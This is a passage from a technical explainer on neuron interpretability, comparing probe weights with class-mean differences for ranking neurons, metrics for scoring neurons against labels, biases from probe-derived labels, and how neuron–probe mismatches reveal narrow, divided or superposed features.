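In the French example, Σw is proportional to (1, 0), so neuron 2's entry is zero. Using the within-class matrix S instead of Σ gives the same direction here, because S times S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is μ₁ − μ₀. Σw and Sw can point in different directions if the probe is penalised or poorly fitted.

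The same matrix explains why cosines can mislead. For any two linear readouts u·a and w·a, the correlation over the dataset is

uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu × wᵀΣw)

The correlation between the outputs of u and w equals their cosine only in special cases, such as when all neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It can also be computed for input weights, using the covariance Σ of the MLP's input. Two vectors at a wide angle can give almost the same output if the activations hardly vary along the directions in which the vectors differ. So a researcher who wants to know whether a neuron and a probe respond to the same inputs should report this correlation alongside the cosine.

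When the probe's weights are optimal in the Gaussian case, the correction returns the class-mean difference, which the researcher could have computed without a probe. The probe is still useful for unlabelled text, because computing the covariance between a neuron and the probe's score requires no labels. But the probe's mistakes then carry over into the pattern, since, as Haufe and colleagues note, a pattern is only as correct as the filter used to compute it.

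Patterns also depend on scale, so multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its pattern entry by ten, although its information about the feature stays the same. Dividing each pattern entry by the neuron's standard deviation solves this. Another weakness is that patterns cannot separate a feature from something that accompanies it. If the French texts were more formal than the others, with an average n that was 0.5 higher, the class-mean difference would be (1.5, 0.5). Neuron 2 would seem to respond to French, though it still tracks only formality.

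### The same divergence in concept vectors

Researchers who study image networks often represent a concept by a direction called a concept activation vector, usually taken from a linear classifier's weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested such vectors on concepts they had put into the images themselves. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the X-rays in one class of a bone-age dataset, and generated cartoon birds whose species depends on a single body part. They could then produce an image with and without the concept and measure the true direction as the change in activations.

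A support vector machine is a linear classifier that maximises the margin between classes. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, and on all three datasets, the class-mean difference was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the two classes better. Rescaling the activations before training brought the weights closer to the true direction, but not as close as the class-mean difference.

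Pahde and colleagues found that the neurons with the largest entries in the class-mean difference for the timestamp responded to timestamps, while those with the largest classifier weights included some that responded to other things.

The definition of the true direction favours the class-mean difference, since averaging the changes over many image pairs also produces a difference between two means. The experiment is still good evidence that classifier weights can point away from the true direction. It does not show that the class-mean difference is reliable when a concept tends to occur alongside other things. The class-mean difference did slightly worse than logistic regression in the experiments with random backgrounds by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, described earlier.

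Later work on image networks starts from the same distinction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) warns that classifier-based vectors pick up noise and unrelated features. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two directions, one that carries the concept's signal and another that reads it out.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares how stable the two kinds of direction are in language models. The study trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the cosine between the two least similar versions. The median for the weights was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while for both the activation pattern and the class-mean difference it was 0.99. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their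 questions, so independent samples would probably agree less. Stability also doesn't prove that a direction is correct, because a bias present throughout the data will produce the same wrong direction every time. But the weights varied much more than the other two directions, and a ranking that changes with the sample can hardly identify a particular neuron.

### Judging a ranking by the accuracy it gives

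Researchers used to check a neuron ranking by training a probe on only the top k neurons and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this accuracy reflects both whether the ranking found informative neurons and how well the classifier uses the neurons it is given. To separate these two factors, they combined rankings from one method with classifiers from another.

Their main model was multilingual BERT, released in 2018, and their "neurons" were the 768 entries of a word's representation. These entries are layer outputs, not neurons in the narrower sense. The experiments covered 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender, with three rankings:

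- The linear ranking sorts neurons by the absolute weights of a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations for each label, then adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves classification.
- The Probeless ranking sorts neurons by the absolute difference between class means, added up over all pairs of labels.

They used each ranking from the top down and from the bottom up, added a random order, and fed as many as 150 neurons from each list to a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

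In almost half of the 156 combinations, all three rankings beat the random order, which beat all three reversed rankings. In the others, the choice of classifier could affect accuracy more than the choice of neurons. In some of these, the Gaussian classifier, given enough neurons in random or even reversed order, was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own top-ranked neurons. In others, the linear classifier beat the Gaussian classifier in the same way.

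Antverg and Belinkov explain the first pattern by memorisation. The Gaussian classifier had lower selectivity, which indicates more memorisation, and the pattern was common for parts of speech, where many labels, such as pronouns, cover a small, fixed set of words. The second pattern appeared when few of the informative neurons had a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly.

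The rankings were still informative, since a given classifier generally did better with top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with bottom-ranked ones. But the linear classifier did better with a few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the same number from its own. Antverg and Belinkov point out that the Gaussian method tests every neuron when choosing the first one and becomes less reliable as the set grows. The French example suggests another reason, which is that a neuron weighted for cancelling a disturbance in other neurons is useless in a small set that leaves those neurons out.

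Probeless usually came third in accuracy, but in the intervention experiments it was better at finding neurons that multilingual BERT used. The accuracy patterns were much the same in XLM-R, another multilingual model.

These results come from models that are now several years old, but accuracy is a weak test in later work too. When Gurnee and colleagues compared methods of selecting neurons, eight random neurons reached an average F1 of 0.755, against 0.890 for neurons selected by class-mean difference. These were MLP neurons in generative language models, so the effect isn't limited to BERT's word representations. However, Gurnee and colleagues retrained logistic regression on every selection, so they did not repeat Antverg and Belinkov's exchange of classifiers.

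### Selecting neurons for a k-sparse probe

Gurnee and colleagues designed their k-sparse probes partly to address this problem. For each layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons whose mean activations differed most between the classes, then selected k of these and retrained the probe on them. Because every selection method ends with the same kind of classifier, differences in F1 come mainly from the neurons selected.

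Besides the class-mean difference and L1-penalised weights, they tried two other single-neuron scores. The F-statistic divides the variation between classes by the variation within them, which also removes the effect of scale. Mutual information measures how much information a neuron's activation gives about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship. It can therefore pick a neuron that takes middling values on French and extreme values elsewhere, but the logistic regression that follows can't use such a neuron.

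Two further methods select neurons as a group. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats until k remain. Optimal sparse probing searches for the classifier with the lowest training loss among those with at most k non-zero weights, and can prove that no other set of k neurons gives a lower loss. It selects the neurons while fitting the classifier, so there is no separate ranking whose quality could be confused with the classifier's.

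The proof covers only the training data and the chosen penalty. Gurnee and colleagues also searched only the 50 neurons with the largest class-mean difference, and they stopped each search after 60 seconds, often before it had finished. The method's average F1 was 0.831 with one neuron and 0.902 with eight, about the same as the class-mean difference for single neurons and slightly better for groups of eight.

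With k = 1, the probe can't use a second neuron to cancel a disturbance. In the French example, a one-neuron probe scores 68% on neuron 1 and 50% on neuron 2, so neuron 2 is no longer a candidate. A researcher can also skip the ranking and train a separate probe on every neuron in the layer. Because this search compares thousands of neurons, the best one may score well partly by luck, so its final score should be measured on examples that weren't used to choose it.

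The problem returns with k = 2, because the best pair in a large layer could be one French neuron and one that tracks only formality. Being in a small, accurate set is therefore not evidence that a neuron carries the feature, and each neuron in the set needs its own one-neuron score. Selecting by class-mean difference avoids picking neurons like neuron 2 but lowers accuracy somewhat. This may partly explain why the group methods did better with eight neurons but not with one.

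### Comparing rankings without known answers

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons in a real model to check a ranking against. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring agreement between methods instead, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative.

The paper first shows why accuracy is a poor test of neuron rankings. On parts of speech in BERT, a linear classifier was 81% accurate with 30 random neurons and 92% accurate with 100. The top 100 Probeless neurons gave 96%, and the top 100 from an L2-penalised probe gave 98%. With that many neurons, accuracy hardly distinguishes a good ranking from a random selection, and it slightly favours rankings that come from a classifier similar to the one used to measure it.

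Their first measure, AvgOverlap, takes the top s neurons from two methods and divides the number in both lists by the number in either list. A method's score is the average of this ratio over all the other methods. The second measure, NeuronVote, also considers the order. Neurons get more points the nearer they are to the top of each method's list, and their total points rank them in a combined list. A method's score is its overlap with that combined list.

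Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three models from 2018 and 2019. These are the averages for parts of speech in BERT, over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference (Probeless) | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, L1 and L2 penalties (Dalvi and colleagues) | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
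| Linear probe, L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap of neuron firings with labels | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

An AvgOverlap of 0.269 means that two lists of equal length share roughly 42% of their neurons. This is far above chance, but a claim about one neuron could still easily depend on the method. Agreement also fell in the last layer: for Dalvi and colleagues' method, NeuronVote dropped from 0.544 in BERT's sixth layer to 0.391 in its twelfth, and it was also lowest in the last layer of the other two models. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to its highly correlated neurons. Weights and class-mean differences diverge under the same condition in the French example.

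Methods can also agree because they make the same mistake. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty, and all three could give a large weight to a neuron like neuron 2. One mistake would then be counted as three pieces of evidence for that neuron. Agreement between a probe's weights and the class-mean difference is therefore more informative, since cancelling noise does not increase a neuron's class-mean difference. The two can still agree on the wrong neuron if the feature is correlated with something else in the dataset.

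## Scoring a neuron's activations against reference labels

To test how well a candidate neuron from the ranking matches the feature, the researcher runs the model on a labelled dataset and records the neuron's activation on every token or passage. Each activation is paired with a yes-or-no label. The researcher then scores how well the activations agree with the labels, using either the raw activations or a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. The threshold, the scoring formula and the source of the labels can each change which neuron scores highest.

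### Choosing a threshold

A threshold can be a fixed activation value or a fixed share of the inputs. A fixed share may cap the score. If a neuron counts as firing on its top 0.5% of inputs and the feature occurs in 1% of all inputs, even a perfect neuron has a recall of only 0.5. Many researchers therefore try several thresholds. *PairSAE* (2026), a study of a protein model, rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, tries thresholds in steps of 0.1, and picks the unit with the highest F1 on validation data. It then tests that unit on separate data to guard against overfitting.

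The choice of threshold can also change which feature a neuron appears to match. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 neuron whose highest activations come from snow and skiing scenes and whose lower ones come from dog-like animals. It looks like a snow neuron unless the threshold is loose enough to include the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng also set each neuron in the network to zero in turn and measured the effect on the model's accuracy and loss. The 2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 10% of its total effect, so a feature that matches only the highest activations leaves most of that effect unexplained.

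### The scores

With a threshold in place, each input falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the feature and make the neuron fire, false positives (FP) make it fire without having the feature, false negatives (FN) have the feature but don't make it fire, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. The common scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

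IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (all inputs)

Intersection over union (IoU) ranks neurons in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are French, and a neuron fires on 80 of those and on 120 other tokens. Its precision is 0.40, its recall 0.80, its F1 0.53 and its IoU 0.36. Its accuracy is 98.6%, but a neuron that never fires would have an accuracy of 99%.

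The baseline for F1 depends on how common the feature is. If a share π of the inputs has the feature, a neuron that fires on every input gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.02 for a feature in 1% of inputs and 0.67 for a feature in half of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) accepts a unit as a match only if its F1 beats a similar frequency-based baseline by a fixed margin.

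Three other scores use the activations without a threshold. One is AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random input with the feature than on a random input without it, counting ties as half.

To compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), the researcher lowers the threshold past one activation at a time, multiplies the precision at each step by the increase in recall, and adds up the products. A neuron with random activations has an AUPRC of about π.

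AUC and AUPRC can differ greatly for rare features. Suppose that, in the same set of 10,000 tokens, a neuron's 100 highest activations are all on English tokens and the next 100 are on the 100 French tokens. Each French token outranks 9,800 of the 9,900 others, so the AUC is 0.99. But the AUPRC is only 0.31, and someone inspecting the neuron's top 100 activations would find no French.

Pearson correlation compares the activations directly with labels of 0 and 1. For such labels it equals

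r = (μ₁ − μ₀) × √(π(1 − π)) / s

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the neuron's mean activations with and without the feature and s is its standard deviation. For a single feature, the square root is the same for every neuron. Ranking neurons by correlation is then the same as ranking them by class-mean difference after standardising their activations.

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) scored neurons directly against concept labels, without a probe. They had a language model write 400 sentences for each concept, such as "cat", and took 1,000 negatives from the sentences for other concepts. They scored every neuron by AUPRC and called it an expert for the concept if its score exceeded a cut-off, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. Random activations would score about 0.29. In a trial on GPT-2, they redrew the sentences eight times, and the sets of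 experts had an overlap of around 0.8.

In the largest Pythia model, concepts that people rate as similar also shared more experts, with a rank correlation of 0.79. People's ratings agree with each other at 0.84. This is good evidence that the sets of experts carry meaning, but it doesn't show that any single neuron in a set represents that set's concept.

### Precision and recall under swapped names

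*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the most thorough comparison of these scores, but it uses "precision" and "recall" the other way round. So far, we have treated the neuron as a classifier for the feature and the labels as the truth, so a labelled input on which the neuron doesn't fire is a false negative. The paper instead treats the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires and the neuron's firings as the truth, which makes the same input a false positive.

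Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. If the proposed explanation is "animal", all six pictures have the feature, so the neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 as a classifier for animals. They report a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 because they use the label to predict the neuron's firing. This reversal doesn't affect F1, IoU, accuracy or correlation, but it does affect AUC and AUPRC. They use the names "AUC" and "AUPRC" for the versions that predict firing from the label, and call the versions defined above "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC".

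Readers comparing results across papers have to check how each paper defines precision and recall. For example, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches units directly to human annotations by F1 and defines precision and recall in the usual way, with the annotations as the truth.

### Which scores fall when the labels are wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that methods for evaluating neuron explanations look very different, but nearly all compare a list of the neuron's activations with a list of how strongly the concept is present in each input. They fit the evaluations of 19 earlier studies into a framework with four components, which are the score, the source of the concept labels, the unit (such as a token or a whole image), and the dataset. They then tested 18 scores while keeping the other three components fixed.

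Their two tests damage correct labels and check whether the score falls. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. The neuron then fires on about twice as many inputs as the labels cover, so it looks too broad for the feature. The extra-labels test gives random inputs positive labels until the number of positive labels doubles, which makes the neuron look too narrow. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, then measured the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001.

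They ran both tests in eight settings, covering image classifiers, GPT-2 and units trained to detect attributes of birds. They also simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly, for features that appear in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and their version of AUPRC passed.

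The table gives average results in the eight settings for 13 of the 18 scores. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which 1 is a perfect result.

| Score, with the neuron as classifier | Name in the paper | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
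| AUPRC, label predicts neuron | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC, neuron predicts label | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| AUC, label predicts neuron | AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC, neuron predicts label | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
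| Accuracy | Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Class-mean difference | MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Accuracy and AUC fail on rare features because both scores are dominated by inputs that neither have the feature nor make the neuron fire. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when a feature is present, the feature occurs in a share γ of the inputs, and half of the feature's positive labels are removed. Accuracy falls by γ/2 and AUC by about γ/4. For a feature in one of 1,000 inputs, these drops are 0.0005 and 0.00025. F1 ignores inputs where the feature is absent and the neuron is silent, so it falls by a third however rare the feature is. Most of the failing scores work well on common features.

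The results barely changed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. This makes the tests more relevant to actual mistakes, such as describing a neuron for all cats as a "black cat" neuron. But passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and three details limit the recommendations we can draw from the table.

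First, cosine similarity depends on a neuron's average activation. In a network with neurons for bird attributes, adding 1 to every activation reduced the cosine similarity result in the known-concepts experiment from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other scores unchanged. The next layer's biases could cancel this constant completely, so adding it need not change what the model computes. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the means before taking the cosine similarity.

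F1 fell with missing labels for 94% of neurons on average across settings, but for only 57% in the final layer of a network that classifies places. F1 hardly changes with missing labels if the threshold is so strict that the neuron fires on only a few of the labelled inputs. A paper that reports F1 should therefore report the threshold too.

Fedzechkina and colleagues treated the neuron as a classifier and scored it by AUPRC. This metric failed the test only on simulated features that occur in half of all inputs. Doubling the positive labels for such a feature marks nearly every input as positive, which would not happen with a rare feature.

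Poor sampling of inputs can make even a good metric unreliable. To reduce labelling, some evaluations take half their inputs from those that activate the neuron most and half at random. With 25 inputs of each kind, adding extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons. Such a sample contains few inputs that have the feature but don't activate the neuron, so it can hardly reveal low recall.

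### Neurons with known concepts

The second experiment tests whether a score can find the right concept for a neuron when the answer is already known. In the last layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one class, and in the last layer of GPT-2, each stands for one possible next token. Oikarinen and colleagues computed every score for every pair of neuron and concept, then measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised this with another AUPRC, computed over pairs instead of inputs.

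In Oikarinen and colleagues' test, correlation averaged 0.88 over ten settings, against 0.77 for their version of AUC. Correlation also had the best average rank. They warn that final-layer neurons, which training ties directly to a class, may behave differently from hidden ones. Their test also compares scores across concepts, whereas a search for a French neuron compares many neurons on one concept. This difference may explain why AUPRC, with the neuron as the classifier, scored only 0.69. It was nearly perfect on 1,000 ImageNet classes but dropped to 0.11 once the concepts included broad groups of classes. Even random activations get an AUPRC equal to the concept's frequency, so broad concepts have a higher baseline. In a search for the best neuron for one feature, that baseline is the same for every neuron.

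Finding the best neuron for a feature can also give a different match from finding the best feature for a neuron. The best neuron for French might match "European languages" even better. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that for 80% to 83% of broad concepts, the sparse autoencoder latent selected for the concept had a higher F1 with a different concept. This was true of only 2.5% to 4.8% of the narrower concepts within them. After finding the best neuron for a feature, a researcher should therefore also score that neuron against related features.

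In one setting, Oikarinen and colleagues scored linear probes as if they were neurons, using human labels as the reference. They trained the probes to detect 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links images and text. The probes were 90% accurate, but correlation, the best scoring formula here, reached only 0.47 at pairing them with their attributes. It reached 0.89 for neurons in another network, each trained to detect one of the same attributes. Many probes must have matched the labels of some other attribute about as well as their own, perhaps because the same birds tend to have both. The paper thus supports correlation and F1 as scoring formulas, but it doesn't show that probes are a good source of labels.

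To compare label sources, Oikarinen and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings, once with human labels and once with labels from SigLIP, a separate model that estimates how well a text describes an image.

| Concepts | Correlation, human labels | Correlation, SigLIP labels | F1, human labels | F1, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet classes and broader groups | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
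| Types of place | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The loss is small for specific classes and large when broad groups are included. SigLIP is also independent of the networks it was used to label. A probe uses activations from the same network as the neuron, so its mistakes are more likely to match the neuron's.

### When probe labels replace human labels

Even a very accurate probe can put neurons in the wrong order. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens have the feature. The probe finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 others, so it makes 109 errors and is 98.9% accurate. Now score three neurons against its output:

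- Neuron A fires on exactly the 100 tokens with the feature. It agrees with the probe on 90 tokens, out of 100 firings and 189 probe labels, so its F1 is 180/289 = 0.62.
- Neuron B fires on exactly the 189 tokens that the probe flags, including all the wrong ones.
- Neuron C makes as many errors of each kind as the probe, but on unrelated tokens. The two agree on about 82 tokens.

| Neuron | F1 against human labels | F1 against probe labels |
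|---|---|---|
| A, perfect | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| B, copies the probe's errors | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| C, errors unrelated to the probe's | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Against the probe labels, neuron B scores far above neuron A, although A is perfect. B and C also get different scores, although they are equally good by the human labels. The probe's 98.9% accuracy hides the problem because its 99 false alarms are only 1% of the tokens without the feature but more than half of the tokens it flags. If half of all tokens had the feature and the probe had the same error rates, neuron A would score 0.94.

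Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests and found that an imperfect reference can cause relatively little bias in the difference between their sensitivities (the medical term for recall). The bias became strong only when one test shared the reference's errors, like neuron B, and the other did not, like neuron A.

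Neurons and probes can be expected to share errors because both depend on the same activations. If the model represents the name "Mitterrand" much like French text, a French neuron and a French probe may both respond to it. Oikarinen and Weng raise a similar concern about automated explanations, where the first step is to write an explanation of a neuron and the second is to predict the neuron's activations from it. They argue that each step should use a different model, because an explanation that gets a concept wrong would still score well if both models made the same mistake.

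### When the neuron is one of the probe's inputs

A probe trained on a layer's neurons computes w·a + b, and the neuron being scored contributes w_i·a_i to that sum. The neuron therefore agrees with the probe partly because it is one of the probe's inputs. In the extreme case, the probe uses only one neuron, and its labels are that neuron's firings at some threshold. The neuron's F1 against the probe is then 1 at that threshold, even if the neuron barely detects the feature. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that including the test under evaluation in the reference leads researchers to overestimate the test's accuracy.

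The remedy is to refit the probe without the neuron and score the neuron against the new probe. Take ten neurons that all detect French equally well, with activations a_i = z + e_i. Here z is 1 for French and 0 otherwise, at even odds, and each e_i is independent noise with variance 1. The best probe simply adds them up. These are the correlations for the first neuron:

| Reference | Correlation with neuron 1 |
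|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.45 |
| Score of the probe on all ten neurons | 0.53 |
| Score of the probe refitted without neuron 1 | 0.37 |

The full probe overstates the match because its score contains the neuron's own noise. With 100 such neurons, the correlation would be 0.46 with the full probe and 0.44 with the refitted one, so the inflation matters mainly for probes that rely on a few neurons.

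Scoring the neuron against the refitted probe understates the match, because the probe's correlation with the human labels is only 0.83. If the neuron's and probe's errors are unrelated within each class, the neuron's correlation with the probe is its correlation with the human labels multiplied by 0.83, or 0.45 × 0.83 = 0.37. A researcher who knows the 0.83 from a labelled sample can divide 0.37 by it to recover the 0.45. If the neuron and probe share errors, this corrected value will be too high.

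Setting the neuron's weight to zero is not a substitute for refitting. In the earlier example with a French neuron and a formality neuron, removing the French neuron's term leaves only the formality neuron with a negative weight, and the resulting score has a correlation of −0.82 with the French neuron.

Refitting also fails in that example, but for a different reason. With only the formality neuron left, the new probe performs at chance. A neuron that is the layer's only source of information about a feature will always score badly against a probe that cannot use it. The refitted probe therefore needs to be checked against human labels. If its accuracy falls sharply, the excluded neuron held information that the other neurons lack, and its low agreement with the new probe is not evidence that it fails to match the feature.

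Moving the probe elsewhere doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The residual stream after the MLP contains the neuron's output, so a probe there reads the neuron indirectly. A probe on the MLP's input avoids this, but the neuron is computed from that input, so the two can still share errors. Refitting the probe on the layer's remaining neurons has the same limitation, since they are also computed from that input.

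### Choosing between human and probe labels

If human labels exist for the test inputs, the neuron should be scored against them. The probe should be trained on other data and scored as a second classifier, on the same inputs and with the same formula. In the example above, neuron A would then get 1.00 and the probe 0.62, and readers wouldn't mistake the probe's errors for the neuron's. For a rare feature, F1 reported with precision and recall is easy to interpret, and correlation adds a check that doesn't depend on the threshold.

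Human labels are preferable only if they are reasonably accurate. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters who judged whether a concept was present in an image. A single rater with that error rate would give the 10,000 tokens 87 correct positive labels and 1,287 wrong ones, and a perfect neuron would get an F1 of 0.12 against those labels. The study therefore combines several ratings per image, taking into account how often raters make mistakes and how rare the concept is.

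The study also shows that a model such as SigLIP is better used to choose which images people label than to supply the labels itself. It favoured images that had high activations and in which SigLIP detected the concept, then weighted each image to correct for the uneven sampling. This took about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to estimate the correlation with similar error. If the model that guides the sampling is inaccurate, the estimate becomes noisier, but with the correction it does not systematically favour neurons that share the model's mistakes. A probe could guide labelling in the same way.

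Labeling only the inputs on which the neuron and the probe disagree is enough to show which is closer to the human labels. For neuron A, that would be 109 of 10,000 tokens. This comparison doesn't give the neuron's recall, because it leaves out the tokens on which both are wrong.

Probe labels alone are reasonable for a first pass over a large unlabelled dataset, or when the claim is about the probe itself. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, accepts experts' readings of an X-ray as the reference for a system meant to find what is visible on that X-ray, but not for a claim that the system detects the disease. Similarly, agreement with a probe can support the claim that a neuron tracks what a linear classifier extracts from the layer, but a claim that the neuron detects French requires labels based on whether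 the text is actually French.

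## What a mismatch between neuron and probe can mean

Suppose the labels and the probe have passed their checks. The probe reaches an F1 of 0.95 for a feature, but the best single neuron in the layer reaches only 0.5. The neuron may cover part of the feature, something wider, several unrelated things, or a neighbouring feature that often occurs alongside it. Precision and recall narrow the possibilities, and the individual errors narrow them further:

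| What the neuron may be | Precision | Recall | What its errors look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the label | High | Low | It misses particular kinds of positive example |
| One of several that divide the feature | High | Low | Other neurons fire on the examples it misses |
| Broader than the label | Low | High | Its false alarms are related to the feature |
| Part of a superposed code | Low | High | Its false alarms have nothing in common |
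| Tuned to an overlapping feature | Middling | Middling | A second property explains both kinds of error |

A threshold that is too strict also lowers recall, so a researcher should lower the threshold and see whether recall rises without much loss of precision before concluding that a neuron is narrow.

### Narrower or broader than the label

In Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they studied, Gurnee and colleagues used a probe for verbs and found a neuron in layer 9 with high precision and low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but misses passive verbs, verbs used as adjectives, and some plural main verbs and past participles. A researcher can find such a pattern by dividing the positive examples into kinds and computing recall for each. If recall is near 1 for infinitives and near 0 for passives, the neuron responds to a narrower feature. If recall is about 0.5 for every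 kind, the neuron is a noisy verb detector.

With their probe for passive verbs, they found the opposite case, a neuron in layer 8 with high recall and low precision. It fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions, such as "by" in "was written by", and on participles that modify a noun, such as "written" in "the letter written by her". The false positives here need sorting, and one simple method is to average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary and read through the tokens from the highest average down.

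This method changed their interpretation of some "athlete" neurons. They had probed on the surnames of athletes from five sports and found neurons that each seemed specific to players of one sport. The token averages showed that most of these neurons respond to anything related to the sport, including its players' names. As in the politician example, they could not have seen this in the original data, because its only basketball-related tokens were players' names. A basketball neuron of this kind is therefore too broad for the label "basketball player" and too narrow for "athlete".

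Low precision can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry, and faceted if it responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. To tell the two apart, they suggest clustering the texts that strongly activate the neuron and checking whether the clusters are related, but they concede that "shared meaning" is still a subjective judgement.

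### One feature divided among several neurons

If a layer has one neuron for each of five equally common sports, each neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 for "athlete", which gives an F1 of 0.33. A narrow neuron also has high precision and low recall, so the researcher has to look at the other neurons in the layer to distinguish it from a divided feature. If the feature is divided, the athletes that the basketball neuron misses each activate one of the other sport neurons, and hardly any athlete activates two.

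Larger models may divide features more finely. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the feature "is in capital letters". A small model may have one neuron for it, while a larger model has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and all-caps shouting online. The best single neuron in the larger model may then score worse on the broad label, even though the model represents capital letters in more detail. A lower score for the best neuron in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the feature.

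### Superposition or a compound feature

The three "social security" neurons described earlier show how a superposed code can work. Each also fires on unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly than on the phrase itself. But these inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations still detects the phrase.

Suppose the phrase accounts for one token in 10,000, and each of the three neurons fires on it and on a random 1% of all other tokens. Each neuron alone then has a precision of 1%. If their false alarms are independent, all three fire together on one in a million of the other tokens. Requiring all three to fire therefore raises precision to 99%.

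Phrases suit this arrangement particularly well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same position, so their signals never add up. Gurnee and colleagues present similar examples for all 21 of their compound words in the early layers of Pythia 1B.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a compound feature, as well as superposition, can make a probe do badly with one neuron and well with three. For example, a model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. No single neuron would identify the group, but a probe could identify this intersection of features by requiring all three neurons to be active. "Athlete" would instead be a union of features, which a probe can identify when any one of the sport neurons is active.

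The table compares idealised versions with three neurons each. In the union, three kinds of athlete are equally common. In the intersection, the three properties are independent and each holds for half of the people in the dataset. The superposed code uses the numbers from the phrase example.

| Arrangement | One neuron's precision | One neuron's recall | F1 with one neuron | F1 with three | Neurons firing on a positive example |
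|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | One |
| Intersection | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | All three |
| Superposition | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Above 0.99 | All three |

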